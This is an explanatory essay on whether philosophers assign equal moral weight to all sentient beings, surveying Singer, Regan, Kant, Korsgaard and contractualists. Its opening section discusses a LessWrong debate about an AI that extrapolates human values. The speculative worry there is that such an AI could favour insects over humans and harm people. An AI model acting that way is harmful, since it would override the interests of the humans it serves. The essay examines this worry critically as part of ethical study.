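# Do Moral Philosophers Give All Sentient Beings Equal Moral Weight?

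## The claim about equal moral weight, and the terms it uses

Many moral philosophers hold that sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad to the one who has them, is enough for a being to matter for its own sake. They disagree about how much each being matters. Some count equally strong interests equally, whether they belong to a person or a fish, and others give a person's interests extra weight. People outside the field sometimes reduce these views to the claim that academic moral philosophers give equal moral weight to every sentient being. This claim has some importance in discussions of artificial intelligence, because some proposals would have a very powerful AI work out humanity's considered values and act on them. If philosophers have already done much of the considering, and if they give an insect the same weight as a human being, such an AI might put the interests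 of insects ahead of ours because insects are far more numerous.

### The exchange between Moret and Dearnaley

Roger Dearnaley, who writes about how to make AI systems pursue the right goals, raised this worry in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI. He was arguing with Adrià Moret, a researcher at the Centre for Animal Ethics at Pompeu Fabra University, who had posted his paper *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* (2023). Moret argues in the paper that there are strong but defeasible reasons for an AI of this kind to start from the wishes of all sentient beings, not only those of humans.

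Dearnaley objected that the paper assumed its conclusion by taking for granted that animal suffering counts. Moret answered that the moral consideration of sentient beings was "already universally accepted in the moral philosophy literature", so he had not argued for it. Dearnaley thought this was plainly false for most of the history of moral philosophy. He wrote that Nietzsche, Hobbes, Aquinas and Plato would all have disputed that humans and ants deserve equal moral consideration, even if ants turned out to feel pain.

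Dearnaley introduced the word "equal" when replying to Moret's claim about the literature. Moret had not used it in that claim, although in the same comment he had mentioned readers of Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* who came to believe that animals deserve equal consideration of their interests.

Moret then narrowed his claim to contemporary philosophy, allowed for occasional dissenters, and cited a recent edited book on moral status. He wrote that contemporary philosophers universally accept that sentience is sufficient for moral patienthood. A moral patient is a being whose interests matter morally for its own sake. Dearnaley replied, only partly joking, that if a superintelligence is given access to that literature, "it will euthanize us all and feed us to ants".

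Moret replied that this did not follow, because the consensus was only that sentience suffices for moral status, and giving sentient animals some consideration would not clearly lead to such an outcome. Dearnaley accepted the distinction and agreed in principle with "some" unspecified amount, but he objected to equal consideration, or anything within a few orders of magnitude of it. He thought an AI trying to do the most good with limited resources would replace people with ants, because an ant needs roughly one ten-millionth of the resources a person does.

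Elsewhere in the thread, Moret had gone further than the consensus he appealed to. When Dearnaley asked whether an ant would get as much weight as a human under his proposal, Moret quoted a passage that he had cut from the published paper. The proposal would apply a principle of equal consideration of interests, and it would weight a being's interests by multiplying the probability that the being is sentient by the strength its interests would have if it were. Dearnaley asked him to suppose that biologists had proved beyond doubt that dust mites are sentient. He asked whether the mites would then deserve equal consideration with humans, and assumed that the answer was yes.

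Moret did not contest the assumption. He answered that the AI would act on what the mites would want after long reflection, which might differ greatly from what they want now. He conceded that without this step ants or dust mites might take over the AI's goals. He also said that Dearnaley's comments had made him less confident that anyone should adopt the proposal, all things considered.

Dearnaley raised the same worry in *AI, Alignment, and Ethics*, his sequence of posts on whose welfare or wishes an AI should serve. In a post added after the exchange, he reported having heard that academic moral philosophers broadly agree that all sentient organisms have equal moral worth, which is a stronger claim than the earlier one that sentient beings count morally. He warned that an AI instructed to extrapolate human values would find plenty of support for equal worth in these philosophers' recent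 work.

### The argument in five premises

Dearnaley did not lay out his reasoning step by step. Filled in, it goes like this:

1. Philosophers agree that sentience is sufficient for moral consideration.
2. Philosophers agree that the interests of all sentient beings deserve equal consideration.
3. Equal consideration of interests means equal weight for each individual.
4. Insects are sentient.
5. An AI that extrapolates human values would adopt what philosophers agree on.

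Therefore such an AI would put insects before people.

The final step also depends on an unstated assumption that the weights of individuals add up, so that two ants count for twice as much as one. Insects have more total weight only because there are so many of them (some 20 quadrillion ants alone, on the estimate Dearnaley used). Utilitarians, who judge actions by the total welfare they produce, add weights this way. Many other moral philosophers refuse to, or do so only within limits.

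Premises 1 and 2 concern what philosophers believe, and both could be true even if the philosophers are mistaken. Premise 5 is a prediction about an AI, separate from the question of whether an AI ought to defer to philosophers. Dearnaley would prefer that it not defer to them. In *AI, Alignment, and Ethics* he holds that using an ethical system to choose between ethical systems is circular, and he looks for a basis in evolutionary psychology and sociology instead.

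### A person, a hen and an ant

Suppose that a person, a hen and an ant are each in pain.

Calling all three sentient means that the pain feels bad to each of them. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI*, a review of three recent books on animal and machine minds, Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong (2025) say that Jonathan Birch defines sentience in essentially this way, as the capacity for conscious experiences that feel good or bad. Moret uses the same definition. An ant that pulls its leg away from a hot surface by reflex, without feeling any pain, does not show sentience in this sense.

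Dearnaley's working definition is looser. In his later post he counted as sentient any multicellular animal with a nervous system of several neurons, if it uses them in a way that suggests senses and behaviour evolved for survival. This includes nearly every animal and does not require that the animal feel anything. Insects are almost trivially sentient by this definition, but whether they are sentient by Moret's is a hard scientific question. The consensus Moret described was about sentience as he defined it, so the argument works only if the word has the same meaning in premise 4.

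Moral consideration is what others owe to a being when its interests matter morally for its own sake. A farmer gives the hen moral consideration by splinting her leg because the break hurts her, but not by splinting it because lame hens lay fewer eggs. If sentience is sufficient for being owed moral consideration, the person, the hen and the ant are all moral patients. Somebody then has a reason to relieve each of them, though this leaves open how strong each reason is.

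Moral status is a being's standing in morality, and philosophers disagree about whether it comes in degrees. On a unitarian view, all moral patients have the same status and differ only in their interests. On a hierarchical view, some have a higher status than others, so a person's pain counts for more than a hen's pain of the same intensity and length.

Equal consideration of interests is the principle that equally strong interests count equally, whoever has them. If a hen's pain is as bad as a person's and lasts as long, there is as much reason to relieve it. The principle does not settle how bad the hen's pain is. If an ant's pain is much fainter than a person's, it counts for much less because it is fainter, not because it is an ant's.

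Equal weight per individual is the stronger claim that each sentient being counts as much as any other, whatever its interests. Dearnaley gave it a fairly exact form in a note to his post. His version rescales welfare before adding it up across creatures, so that the range from a life barely worth living to the best state a creature can reach is the same for an ant as for a human. He intended this to protect against "utility monsters", imaginary beings with so much capacity for welfare that they would have a claim on everything. He says it fails because ants need so few resources to stay happy that the rescaling turns them into utility monsters.

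Some invented figures show how much these ideas differ. A being's welfare range is the distance between the best and worst states it can experience. In this example, the range is 100 units for the person, 20 for the hen and 1 for the ant, and each is in pain that takes up half of its range. For equal weight per individual, the table applies Dearnaley's kind of rescaling to the whole range.

| Position | Person's pain | Hen's pain | Ant's pain | Ants in pain needed to match the person |
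|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience suffices for consideration | counts | counts | counts | no answer |
| Equal consideration of interests | 50 | 10 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Equal weight per individual | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Hierarchical view (hen's interests at a tenth, ant's at a hundredth) | 50 | 1 | 0.005 | 10,000 |

The last column makes sense only for someone who is willing to add pains together across individuals.

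### Accepting one premise and rejecting the next

A philosopher with a hierarchical view can accept that sentience is enough for moral consideration but deny that all sentient beings deserve equal consideration. On this view, a hen's pain matters, but a person's matters more even when the two pains are equally bad. A philosopher can also hold both positions by appealing to rights. Deontologists judge acts by duties and rights, and contract theorists derive morality from terms that people could agree to. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong report that both groups commonly accept some version of the view that beings that can consciously deliberate about what to do at a human level or above deserve at least equal rights with humans. Someone who believes this can also think it is wrong to hurt a hen for no good reason, while holding that a person has protections the hen lacks.

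A philosopher can also reject equality in the ant's favour. In *Invertebrate Ethics*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp argues that justice favours giving priority to the interests of most invertebrates, because their lives are worth so much less to them than most vertebrates' lives are to vertebrates. On this view, an ant has a stronger claim to help because its life has little value to it, much as a person might have a stronger claim because they are badly off. We therefore can't infer how much weight a philosopher gives an ant's interests from how good that philosopher thinks its life is alone. Crisp also thinks that invertebrates might have moral standing without being sentient, if their lives contain other elements of welfare. That is compatible with premise 1, since sentience can be enough for moral consideration without being necessary.

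It is even easier to accept equal consideration while rejecting equal weight per individual. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong formulate the principle that the moral concern we owe to a being is proportional to its capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. They say that classical utilitarians and others commonly accept this principle or something close to it. With the invented figures, the hen gets a fifth of the concern that the person gets and the ant gets a hundredth, because of their capacities rather than their species.

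Moret's formula has the same structure. If the ant has a one-in-five chance of being sentient, its pain of 0.5 units enters the calculation as 0.1. If biologists proved that ants are sentient, the figure would rise to 0.5, which is still a hundredth of the person's 50. Dearnaley left out this second factor, the strength of the interests, when asking about the dust mites. Even if the mites were certain to be sentient, they would count as much as humans only if their interests were as strong as human interests, and someone would have to defend that claim separately.

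This does not eliminate the conclusion, however. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note that if insects have even a millionth of the average human's capacity for pleasure and pain, their combined interests would vastly outweigh those of humanity. They take no position on whether readers should accept that result or treat it as a reason to reject the principle behind it. Dearnaley, too, was worried about anything remotely close to equality, not just equality itself. A second version of the argument therefore drops equal weight per individual and relies on the number of insects and the size of their welfare ranges, but it still depends on philosophers agreeing about equal consideration.

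Surveys of philosophers and a representative sample of their published work would be evidence about whether they agree on sentience and on equal consideration. The texts in which they explain equal consideration would show whether it implies equal weight for each individual. Experiments on insect behaviour and nervous systems, interpreted using a theory of consciousness, would be evidence about whether insects are sentient. Written proposals for extrapolating human values, and how AI systems reason about those values, would bear on whether an AI would follow the philosophers.

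## Whether sentience is enough for moral consideration

According to Premise 1, philosophers hold that sentience is sufficient for moral consideration, whatever else a being can or cannot do. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, gave this view its best-known early statement in a 1789 book. Comparing the treatment of animals with slavery, he wrote that the colour of someone's skin is no reason to abandon them to a tormentor, and that people might one day see that the number of a creature's legs is no reason either. He considered drawing the line at reason or speech, but rejected both in favour of the question "Can they suffer?" Lori Gruen and Susana Monsó quote the passage in *The Moral Status of Animals*, their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, revised in 2024.

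### From suffering to a reason for others

Peter Singer, the Australian philosopher whose *Animal Liberation* appeared in 1975, built an argument on Bentham's question. It goes roughly like this:

1. A being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering.
2. If a being has an interest, others have a reason to take that interest into account for the being's own sake.
3. They have this reason whether or not the being has any further property, such as reason or language.

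Therefore any being that can suffer deserves moral consideration.

It follows almost trivially that a being that can suffer has an interest in not suffering, because suffering feels bad to it and so makes its life go worse. Nothing anyone does to a stone makes things go worse for the stone. In *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness* (2024), the Oxford philosopher Andreas Mogensen sums up Singer's position as two claims: a being has moral standing if and only if its life can go better or worse for it, and its life can go better or worse for it if and only if it is sentient. Premise 1 needs only one direction of each claim, that sentience is enough for a being's life to go better or worse for it, and that this is enough for moral standing.

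The claim that a being's interests give others reasons to act is a moral one, and some theories make it easier to accept. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum point out that utilitarians have little trouble with it, because they often think morality is about protecting and promoting interests. Someone who thinks morality comes from an agreement among rational agents can't get from interests to reasons so directly.

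Jaworska and Tannenbaum also distinguish two understandings of what it means for a being to matter morally. Utilitarians mean that its pleasure and pain count in calculating which act is best. Non-utilitarians usually mean that there are reasons to act for its sake that come before any such calculation, and that someone who ignores them wrongs it. Two philosophers can therefore accept premise 1 but disagree about whether a farmer who hurts a hen for a larger benefit elsewhere wrongs the hen.

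Most opponents attack the last step. They can grant that pain is bad for the hen and still say that it gives others a reason to act only if the hen is also rational, can keep agreements, or belongs to the right species. Singer's side can answer with an ordinary case. If you are standing on someone's foot, you have a reason to get off because it hurts them, and that doesn't seem to depend on whether they are rational.

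Sentience comes in degrees, as *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out, so anyone who bases moral status on it has to justify a threshold for how much is enough. Singer's reasoning suggests a very low threshold, since even a faint pain is bad for whoever feels it.

### The argument from species overlap

Those who would exclude animals usually name something that humans have and animals lack, such as language, moral responsibility or the ability to reflect on what to do. The argument from species overlap, which many authors call the argument from marginal cases, is a general reply to such proposals:

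1. If lacking some capacity is enough to put a being outside moral consideration, it puts every being that lacks it outside, human or not.
2. For any capacity that all other animals lack, some humans lack it too.
3. We owe those humans moral consideration for their own sake.

Therefore lacking such a capacity is not enough to put a being outside moral consideration.

Newborns cannot speak, and some people with severe brain damage never will. If moral consideration required language, nobody would have any reason to spare them pain for their own sake, a conclusion very few people can accept.

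Horta (2010), in *El fracaso de las respuestas al argumento de la superposición de especies*, argues that no testable criterion for moral consideration is met by all humans and only humans, unless it simply defines humans as the ones who count. "Being human" covers the right individuals, but it restates the conclusion. Gruen and Monsó also examine several supposedly unique human abilities and find versions of them in other animals. Meerkats, for instance, risk their own safety to stay with sick or injured relatives.

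Horta dislikes the name "marginal cases" because he thinks it reinforces confusion about what the argument challenges. In *The Scope of the Argument from Species Overlap*, he argues that the argument challenges appeals to special relations as well as appeals to capacities. An appeal to relations might limit consideration to those with whom we have ties of affection or community. Requiring ties of affection would exclude an abandoned infant whom nobody knows about. If the relevant tie is shared species membership, Jaworska and Tannenbaum object that a tie gives reasons only to those who share it, so an intelligent Martian would lack the reason humans have not to kill a human infant.

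The overlap argument compares animals with humans, so it covers only animals at least as capable as the least capable human, which may leave out ants. The American philosopher Tom Regan based moral consideration on being the "subject of a life", a being that wants, believes, remembers and expects things. A hen might meet this standard, but an ant might not, even if it feels pain. To include ants, defenders of the overlap argument need an example of a human who can feel pain and do almost nothing else, or they have to rely on Singer's claim that feeling pain is enough by itself.

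### Appeals to kind and to potential

Carl Cohen, an American philosopher who defended animal experiments in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1986, replied that the test of capacity for moral judgement applies to kinds of beings, not to individual humans. An infant or a severely impaired adult belongs to a kind whose members normally have this capacity, and a dog does not. This reply does not favour humans merely for being human, since an impaired member of a rational Martian species would get the same treatment.

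The view that individuals get moral status from belonging to a rational kind has trouble explaining why membership should matter. Species membership depends on such things as descent, DNA and who can breed with whom. If rationality makes the species morally special, critics ask why an individual without rationality should get its status from the others. Jeff McMahan, whose example Jaworska and Tannenbaum retell, imagines chimpanzees enhanced until they think as well as we do. Once these Superchimps outnumber the ordinary chimps, the norm for the species changes, and on this view the ordinary chimps gain a higher status although nothing about them is different. The problem remains if "species" is replaced with some less biological "kind", because that kind either excludes humans who can never reason or includes them on grounds, such as their genes, that have no obvious moral importance.

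Others appeal to the newborn's potential to reason, which the puppy lacks. The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no claim to command the military. Defenders reply that we do treat people differently because of what they may become, for instance by giving music scholarships to promising children. But the argument from potential doesn't cover a person whose severe impairment is permanent, or an infant who will die of a disease before learning to reason.

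An appeal to kind or potential would not refute premise 1 even if it succeeded. These replies mostly concern full moral status, the strongest set of protections, which most people think infants have and dogs lack. Someone can explain why the infant has more protection than the dog without showing that the dog has none. To reject premise 1, they would also have to claim that a being must belong to the right kind or have the right potential to matter at all, and the foot example counts against that.

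### Kant and Korsgaard

Immanuel Kant excluded animals from direct moral consideration. In the *Groundwork* of 1785, he wrote that rational beings are ends in themselves, while beings without reason have only relative value, as means. He still thought we should be kind to animals. In his lectures, he described a man who shoots his dog because it is too old to be useful, and said that the man "does not fail in his duty to the dog". Kant thought the man damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. Philosophers call the duty to be kind to animals an indirect duty, because it concerns animals but Kant thought we owe it to human beings.

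The usual objection to Kant's account is that it misidentifies who is wronged. Gruen and Monsó argue that a person who sets a cat on fire wrongs the cat and does not merely disrespect humanity. Kant's account also has trouble with infants, who are not yet rational. A Kantian could reply that we protect infants indirectly too, but few people want to say that burning a baby is wrong only because of how it affects the rest of us.

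Later Kantians have tried to include animals within Kant's framework. Allen Wood argues that respect for rational nature extends to beings that have only part of it, or the conditions that make it possible. Christine Korsgaard goes further. Although she has long held that only humans can step back from their desires and ask whether those desires are good reasons to act, she argues that what we ask others to respect is often something we want as animals, such as freedom from pain.

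Her book *Fellow Creatures* (2018) develops this into an argument that animals are ends in themselves. When we pursue what is good for us, we treat it as something everyone has reason to respect. We make that claim as creatures for whom things can go well or badly, and not just as rational agents. Other animals are such creatures too, so consistency requires us to count their good as well. Only rational beings can make moral laws and hold each other to them, but those laws also protect other animals.

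A stricter Kantian could object that a desire acquires value only when a rational being endorses it, and that hens don't endorse their desires. Korsgaard can answer that when we endorse avoiding our own pain, we endorse it as good for a creature that feels, and a hen feels too. Even if this doesn't satisfy other Kantians, it defends premise 1 without relying on utilitarianism.

### Contracts and rights

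Contractualism explains why the parties to an agreement have moral status, but a hen can't be a party to one. Peter Carruthers argues from this that animals lack moral standing, most fully in *The Animals Issue* (1992). He still condemns cruelty to them because he thinks it shows a bad character.

Infants and severely impaired adults cannot bargain either, so Carruthers needs to explain why they differ from animals. Part of his answer is that people could reasonably refuse any agreement that left out their children and others they love. He also argues that a society that denied standing to some humans would be unstable, while one that denies it to animals need not be. *The Argument from Species Overlap* (Ehnert 2002) defends the overlap argument against this sort of reply. Jaworska and Tannenbaum report a dispute about whether such considerations give us reasons to act for the infant's own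 sake at all. If the infant has protection only because its parents would otherwise reject the agreement, it matters in much the way a treasured possession does. Carruthers would then be excluding animals only by rejecting the claim that we owe such humans consideration for their own sake.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism is more accommodating. He argues in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) that an act is wrong if every principle that would allow it could reasonably be rejected by someone. He intends this to cover only the part of morality concerned with what people owe one another. Outside that part, he accepts that we have reason to prevent pain in any creature that can feel it. He also considers letting a trustee reject principles on an animal's behalf, which would bring animals into the part about what we owe. Someone who follows Scanlon can therefore doubt that we owe the hen anything,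 in his strict sense, while agreeing that her pain gives us a reason to help.

Cohen held that rights are claims that arise only among beings capable of moral judgement, so animals have no rights for an experimenter to violate. But he also said that we have obligations to treat animals humanely because they are sentient. Regan thought that animals do have rights and that experimenting on them violates those rights. The two disagreed about what we may do to laboratory animals, but both thought that the animals' suffering matters morally.

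### Sentience may be enough without being necessary

Philosophers have recently given a lot of attention to the other half of Singer's position, that nothing matters morally unless it is sentient. As Crisp's remark about invertebrates suggested, a being could lack sentience and still matter for some other reason. Some environmental philosophers think so because they believe plants or ecosystems have a good of their own.

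A newer argument holds that something with no consciousness at all would matter morally if it had desires. Anything that can be better or worse off has some moral standing, and on a popular theory of welfare, beings are better off when their desires come true. A desire doesn't have to be conscious, since a person can want to finish a series of novels for years while hardly ever thinking about it. Mogensen reports that Shelly Kagan and Gwen Bradford both accept this reasoning.

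Stated this simply, the argument seems to give corporations moral standing, because many philosophers think companies literally want things. Mogensen avoids that result by distinguishing two kinds of desire. The first is for anything you are motivated to bring about, including attending a dull meeting. The second is only for things you feel some pull towards or enthusiasm for, and Mogensen thinks only this kind bears on how well your life goes. This second kind involves emotion or something like it, so the question is then whether emotions can occur without consciousness.

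In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Mogensen gave the example of a driver whose steering fails at 60 miles per hour. The driver focuses entirely on stopping the car and realises only afterwards how frightened they were. The interviewer, Zershaaneh Qureshi, objected that an unnoticed emotion in a conscious being is different from an emotion in a being that has never been conscious. Mogensen agreed that someone could accept his examples and still deny that such a being could have emotions. He also finds it intuitive, though he isn't sure, that an unconscious being's interests would count for little against those of a conscious one.

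Autonomy might also be a basis for moral consideration. In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) describes an imaginary agent called Artemis, who reflects rationally, makes sound judgements about value and acts on them, but has no emotions. He argues that nothing can make her life go better or worse, yet we could still wrong her by overriding her choices. We already accept that people can wrong us without harming us. For example, a friend who secretly breaks into your accounts and invests your money well has wronged you, even though you end up richer. However, Mogensen told 80,000 Hours that he leans towards thinking autonomy requires consciousness, because rational beliefs about the world seem to depend on conscious perception.

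David Chalmers, a philosopher of mind, gives the related case of "Vulcans", who are conscious and highly intelligent but never feel pleasure, pain or any emotion. Chalmers thinks they matter morally, and Mogensen agrees that it would be wrong to kill millions of them to give a hamster a treat. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, denies that they have moral status. He argues that any explanation of why wholly unconscious beings lack moral status also excludes the Vulcans.

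These arguments would add beings to the moral community without removing any. Whichever side is right about Artemis or the Vulcans, a hen that feels pain still qualifies. Mogensen doubts that consciousness is enough when nothing feels good or bad. He borrows the example of a creature fixed to the sea floor whose only experience is an occasional faint brightness, and he is inclined to say that it has no moral claim on us. This creature is conscious but not sentient in the sense meant in premise 1, so it isn't a counterexample to that premise.

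### How settled the question is

The two encyclopedia entries support something weaker than the universal acceptance Moret first claimed. Gruen and Monsó write that many people still reject the arguments for the moral consideration of animals, but that most now recognise how difficult it is to show that only humans have moral status. They describe which side has the harder case to make and give no count of philosophers. Both also work on animal ethics, so their sense of the field may lean towards the views of people who take the subject seriously enough to write about it.

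Some of the disagreement comes from philosophers who are sympathetic to animals. Elizabeth Anderson thinks that whether a creature deserves moral consideration depends on the relations it can have with us, not on its own properties alone. Cora Diamond and Stephen Clark think that arguments about which capacities confer status miss what is wrong with cruelty. These philosophers don't want people to hurt hens, but they would not put their reasons in the form of premise 1.

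Jaworska and Tannenbaum focus mostly on who has full moral status, and they conclude that no existing theory fully justifies the common view that all infants and impaired adults have it while most animals do not. They are less troubled by the idea that sentience gives a being some status. Among theories that reserve full status for beings with sophisticated minds, they find that some, like Kant's, give other beings none, some don't address whether other beings have any, and some, like McMahan's, give every sentient being at least a little.

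## Equal consideration of interests and the value of lives

According to premise 3, anyone who gives equal consideration to the interests of all sentient beings must also give those beings equal weight. Singer, who did more than anyone else to make the principle of equal consideration famous, rejected this inference in the first chapter of *Animal Liberation*. He argued against speciesism, which is giving a being's interests more or less weight because of its species, but wrote that someone can reject speciesism without thinking that all lives are of equal worth.

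### What Singer's principle equalises

In *Practical Ethics* (1979), Singer states the principle that, when deciding what to do, we should give equal weight to the like interests of everyone our actions affect. Interests are alike in this sense when they are about equally strong. In a 1974 passage that Gruen and Monsó quote in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, he compares people who break this principle to racists, who give greater weight to the interests of their own race. Speciesists, he says, let the interests of their own species override the "greater interests" of other species. He is objecting there to putting smaller human interests before greater animal ones, so his objection doesn't apply to someone who saves a person before a dog because the person has more to lose.

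Equal consideration often leads to unequal treatment. In one of Singer's examples, a doctor reaches two earthquake victims with two doses of morphine. One victim has a crushed leg and is in agony, and the other has a gashed thigh and is in slight pain. Equal treatment would mean one dose each, but equal consideration of their interests means giving both doses to the victim with the crushed leg, because the second dose would relieve more pain for that victim than for the other.

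The principle can even favour helping the person who is already better off. Singer imagines one victim who has lost a leg and may lose a toe from the other foot, and a second who may lose a leg. If there are only enough supplies to treat one of them, the principle favours saving the leg, although this leaves the first victim even worse off relative to the second.

The same act can also affect different beings differently. Singer points out in *Animal Liberation* that an open-handed slap barely hurts a horse but hurts a baby a good deal, so slapping the baby is worse. A harder blow, perhaps with a heavy stick, would hurt the horse as much as the slap hurts the baby, and inflicting it for no good reason would be just as wrong. Some interests have no counterpart in other species. In a 2023 article for the Polish journal *Etyka*, Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer give the example of learning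 a foreign language, which many humans have an interest in but, as far as anyone knows, no other animal does.

Accepting the principle also doesn't require adding up interests across individuals. Richard Ryder, the psychologist who coined the word "speciesism" in 1970, holds that a given amount of pain matters equally in a dog and in a human. But he refuses to total the pains of different individuals, because nobody feels the total. In the same issue of Etyka, he writes that one individual in agony matters more than a million who suffer slightly. Ryder could therefore grant that an ant's pain counts as much as an equal human pain and still deny that the number of ants is a reason to put them first.

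### Why killing a person is usually worse

Singer thinks that a being's other abilities don't affect how bad its pain is, but do affect how valuable its life is. Someone who has been hoping and working for a future goal loses the point of that effort if they are killed. A being that has no idea it has a future can't lose anything in this way. In *Animal Liberation*, he says it isn't arbitrary to hold that the life of a self-aware being that can plan and think abstractly is more valuable than the life of a being without these capacities.

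*Practical Ethics* compares lives through a thought experiment in which you live for a while as a horse, with only a horse's mind, then as a human, and finally enter a third state where you remember exactly what both were like. You could then choose between the two lives without favouring either species. Singer tentatively suggests that you would tend to prefer the life with more self-awareness and a wider range of experiences. A critic could reply that you would think like a human in the third state, and so would miss the things that humans enjoy.

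Gruen and Monsó describe a related argument in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, about a family trying to survive a bitter winter in the far north. If the family kills a seal painlessly, it may not frustrate a wish to go on living, because the seal may have no such wish, whereas killing a passing explorer would frustrate one. The argument depends on what each animal's mind is like, and some animals may plan ahead. Mathias Osvath gave evidence for a court case about chimpanzees that great apes can prepare themselves for future actions.

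Singer says "usually" because he bases the value of a life on mental capacities, not species. He accepts that a chimpanzee's life can be more valuable than the life of a human with very severe and permanent brain damage. Many people find this appalling, and it is one reason some philosophers look for a higher status that all humans share. Singer's view is also far from giving each individual equal weight, since he doesn't think even all human lives have equal value.

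Singer's reason for thinking death worse for a planner fits best with the theory that having our desires satisfied is good for us, which he held when he wrote these books. De Lazari-Radek and Singer now favour hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain make a life go better or worse. They use Derek Parfit's example of meeting a likeable stranger on a train and strongly hoping she will recover from an illness. You never see her again, and they find it hard to believe that her recovery would make your life go better. The same reasoning applies to a murder victim, who doesn't experience the failure of their plans either. A hedonist therefore has to explain the difference between killing a person and killing a hen mainly by how much pleasure each would have had, along with the grief and fear that killing people causes.

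### Regan's equal inherent value

Tom Regan comes closer to premise 3, because he claims that individuals are equal. In a new preface to his 1983 book *The Case for Animal Rights*, Regan (2004) explains that every subject of a life has inherent value, or value as an end in itself. An individual either has this value or lacks it, and all who have it have it equally, regardless of their talent, happiness or usefulness. A raccoon therefore has the same right to respectful treatment as a professor, and nobody may harm either merely to benefit others. Regan concludes that people should stop using animals for food, fashion and research altogether.

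Regan does not claim that this equality extends to every sentient being, because some may lack the beliefs, memories and expectations that make an animal a subject of a life. He draws a deliberately cautious line at mentally normal mammals aged one year or more, which he thinks qualify wherever the true boundary lies. He later argued that there is abundant reason to include birds and that fish may qualify too. He treats being a subject of a life as sufficient for inherent value, which leaves open whether simpler animals might have such value on some other basis. He gives no argument that an insect has inherent value merely because it feels pain.

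The case that has caused Regan the most trouble involves a lifeboat with room for four that holds four humans and a dog. All of them will die unless one goes overboard, and he says it should be the dog. He adds that it would be right to throw a million dogs overboard to save one human.

To defend this, Regan distinguishes an individual's inherent value from the value of its life, meaning how much it loses by dying. R. G. Frey had objected that some human lives are clearly worse than others. Regan replied that this is true of lives but not of the individuals who live them. In the lifeboat case, he measures the harm of death by the opportunities for satisfaction it takes away, and he thinks any reasonable person would agree that each human would lose more than the dog.

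He then applies what he calls the worse-off principle. When we have to override somebody's rights, and one individual would suffer a greater harm than any of the others, we should spare that individual, however many others there are. Edwards, in *Tom Regan's Seafaring Dog and (Un)Equal Inherent Worth*, sets out this principle alongside Regan's rule for cases where everyone faces a comparable harm, which is to override the rights of the few. A million dogs can't outweigh one human because Regan compares the human's loss with each dog's loss separately and never adds the dogs' losses together.

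Edwards thinks Regan has abandoned his own theory at this point. If the dog and the human have equal inherent value, then death destroys an equal amount of it in each, yet Regan counts only the satisfactions they would lose. Edwards argues that we should choose between equals by drawing lots. Regan had rejected a lottery because he thought no reasonable person would give the dog an equal chance. Edwards agrees that the dog should not get an equal chance, but concludes that Regan should therefore give up the claim that the two have equal inherent value. He thinks being a subject of a life comes in degrees, because memory, emotion and a sense of the future do.

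Edwards's point about destroyed value isn't decisive, because it assumes that we should preserve as much inherent value as possible, while Regan follows Kant in treating inherent value as a reason to respect whoever has it. Edwards's objection about the lottery is harder to answer. If four people and a dying man were in the boat, many of us would think that equal respect gave the dying man an equal chance, even though he had less to lose, but Regan's reasoning seems to imply that he should be thrown overboard. Edwards also retells an example of Judith Barad-Andrade's, in which the humans are companionless cynics who spend their free time watching television, and the dog has puppies waiting at home and has just rescued a child from a fire. It isn't obvious that each of these humans has more satisfaction ahead than the dog.

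Singer accused Regan of a different inconsistency. He asked why, if we may drown a dog to save people, we may not experiment on a sick dog to save people with the same disease. Regan answered that no one in the lifeboat is there because someone violated their rights, while researchers violate an animal's rights by bringing it into the laboratory. Gayle Dean-Bass, commenting on the preface when it appeared online, imagined a case without that difference, in which a dog is in the laboratory only as a researcher's companion when everyone there, including the dog, catches an unknown illness. Regan could say instead that the people in the boat need the dog's place and would be just as safe if it had never been aboard, while the experimenters need the dog itself. That answer fits his rule against treating animals as resources.

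Philosophers still argue about the lifeboat case. Daniel Kary, in *Direct Moral Standing and Regan's Lifeboat Cases* (2018), calls saving the human "not obviously consistent" with equal inherent value. He proposes that we should save the human because the human's possible experiences have greater value. *Rejecting an Additive Solution to Regan's Lifeboat Case* (2024) disputes this solution. Michael (1997), in *Environmental Egalitarianism and ‘Who do you Save?’ Dilemmas*, draws on Singer and Regan to distinguish equality as equal treatment from the claim that lives are equally valuable. Singer and Regan both accept some form of the first and reject the second. Regan's reasoning about the million dogs implies that no number of ants would outweigh a person in the lifeboat, even if ants turned out to be subjects of a life.

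### How unitarians compare harms

Singer and Regan both hold unitarian views, since neither gives an interest more weight because of the rank of the being who has it. Shelly Kagan rejects such views in favour of a hierarchy and would allow rank to affect the weight. A unitarian who thinks a harm is worse for a person than for a hen has to explain this by a difference in the harm itself.

How bad a pain is depends on its intensity and duration, while how bad a death is depends on the future the victim would have had and, on some theories, on the plans it cuts short. Duration is easy to measure in any species. Intensity is much harder, because a hen can't rate her pain out of ten, and even if she could, the rating would measure only how bad it was by her own standards. To compare her pain with a person's, we also need her welfare range, the span between the best and worst states possible for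 her. If two animals are each halfway to their worst possible state, the one with the wider range is suffering more.

### Estimating welfare ranges

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, tried to estimate these ranges for 11 farmed species in its Moral Weight Project. It assumed a unitarian view and hedonism, which together imply that animals' welfare ranges differ only because their best and worst feelings differ in intensity.

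Nobody can measure those intensities directly, so the researchers started from theories about what pleasure and pain are for. In some theories, these feelings help an animal recognize what is good or bad for it. In others, they let it compare options on a common scale when making decisions, and in still others, they help it learn. This suggested that animals with richer emotions or more complex thinking and decision-making might have wider ranges of intensity. The team then searched the scientific literature for over 100 traits that might indicate such capacities. One was reversal learning, the ability to stop doing something that used to bring a reward and switch to something else.

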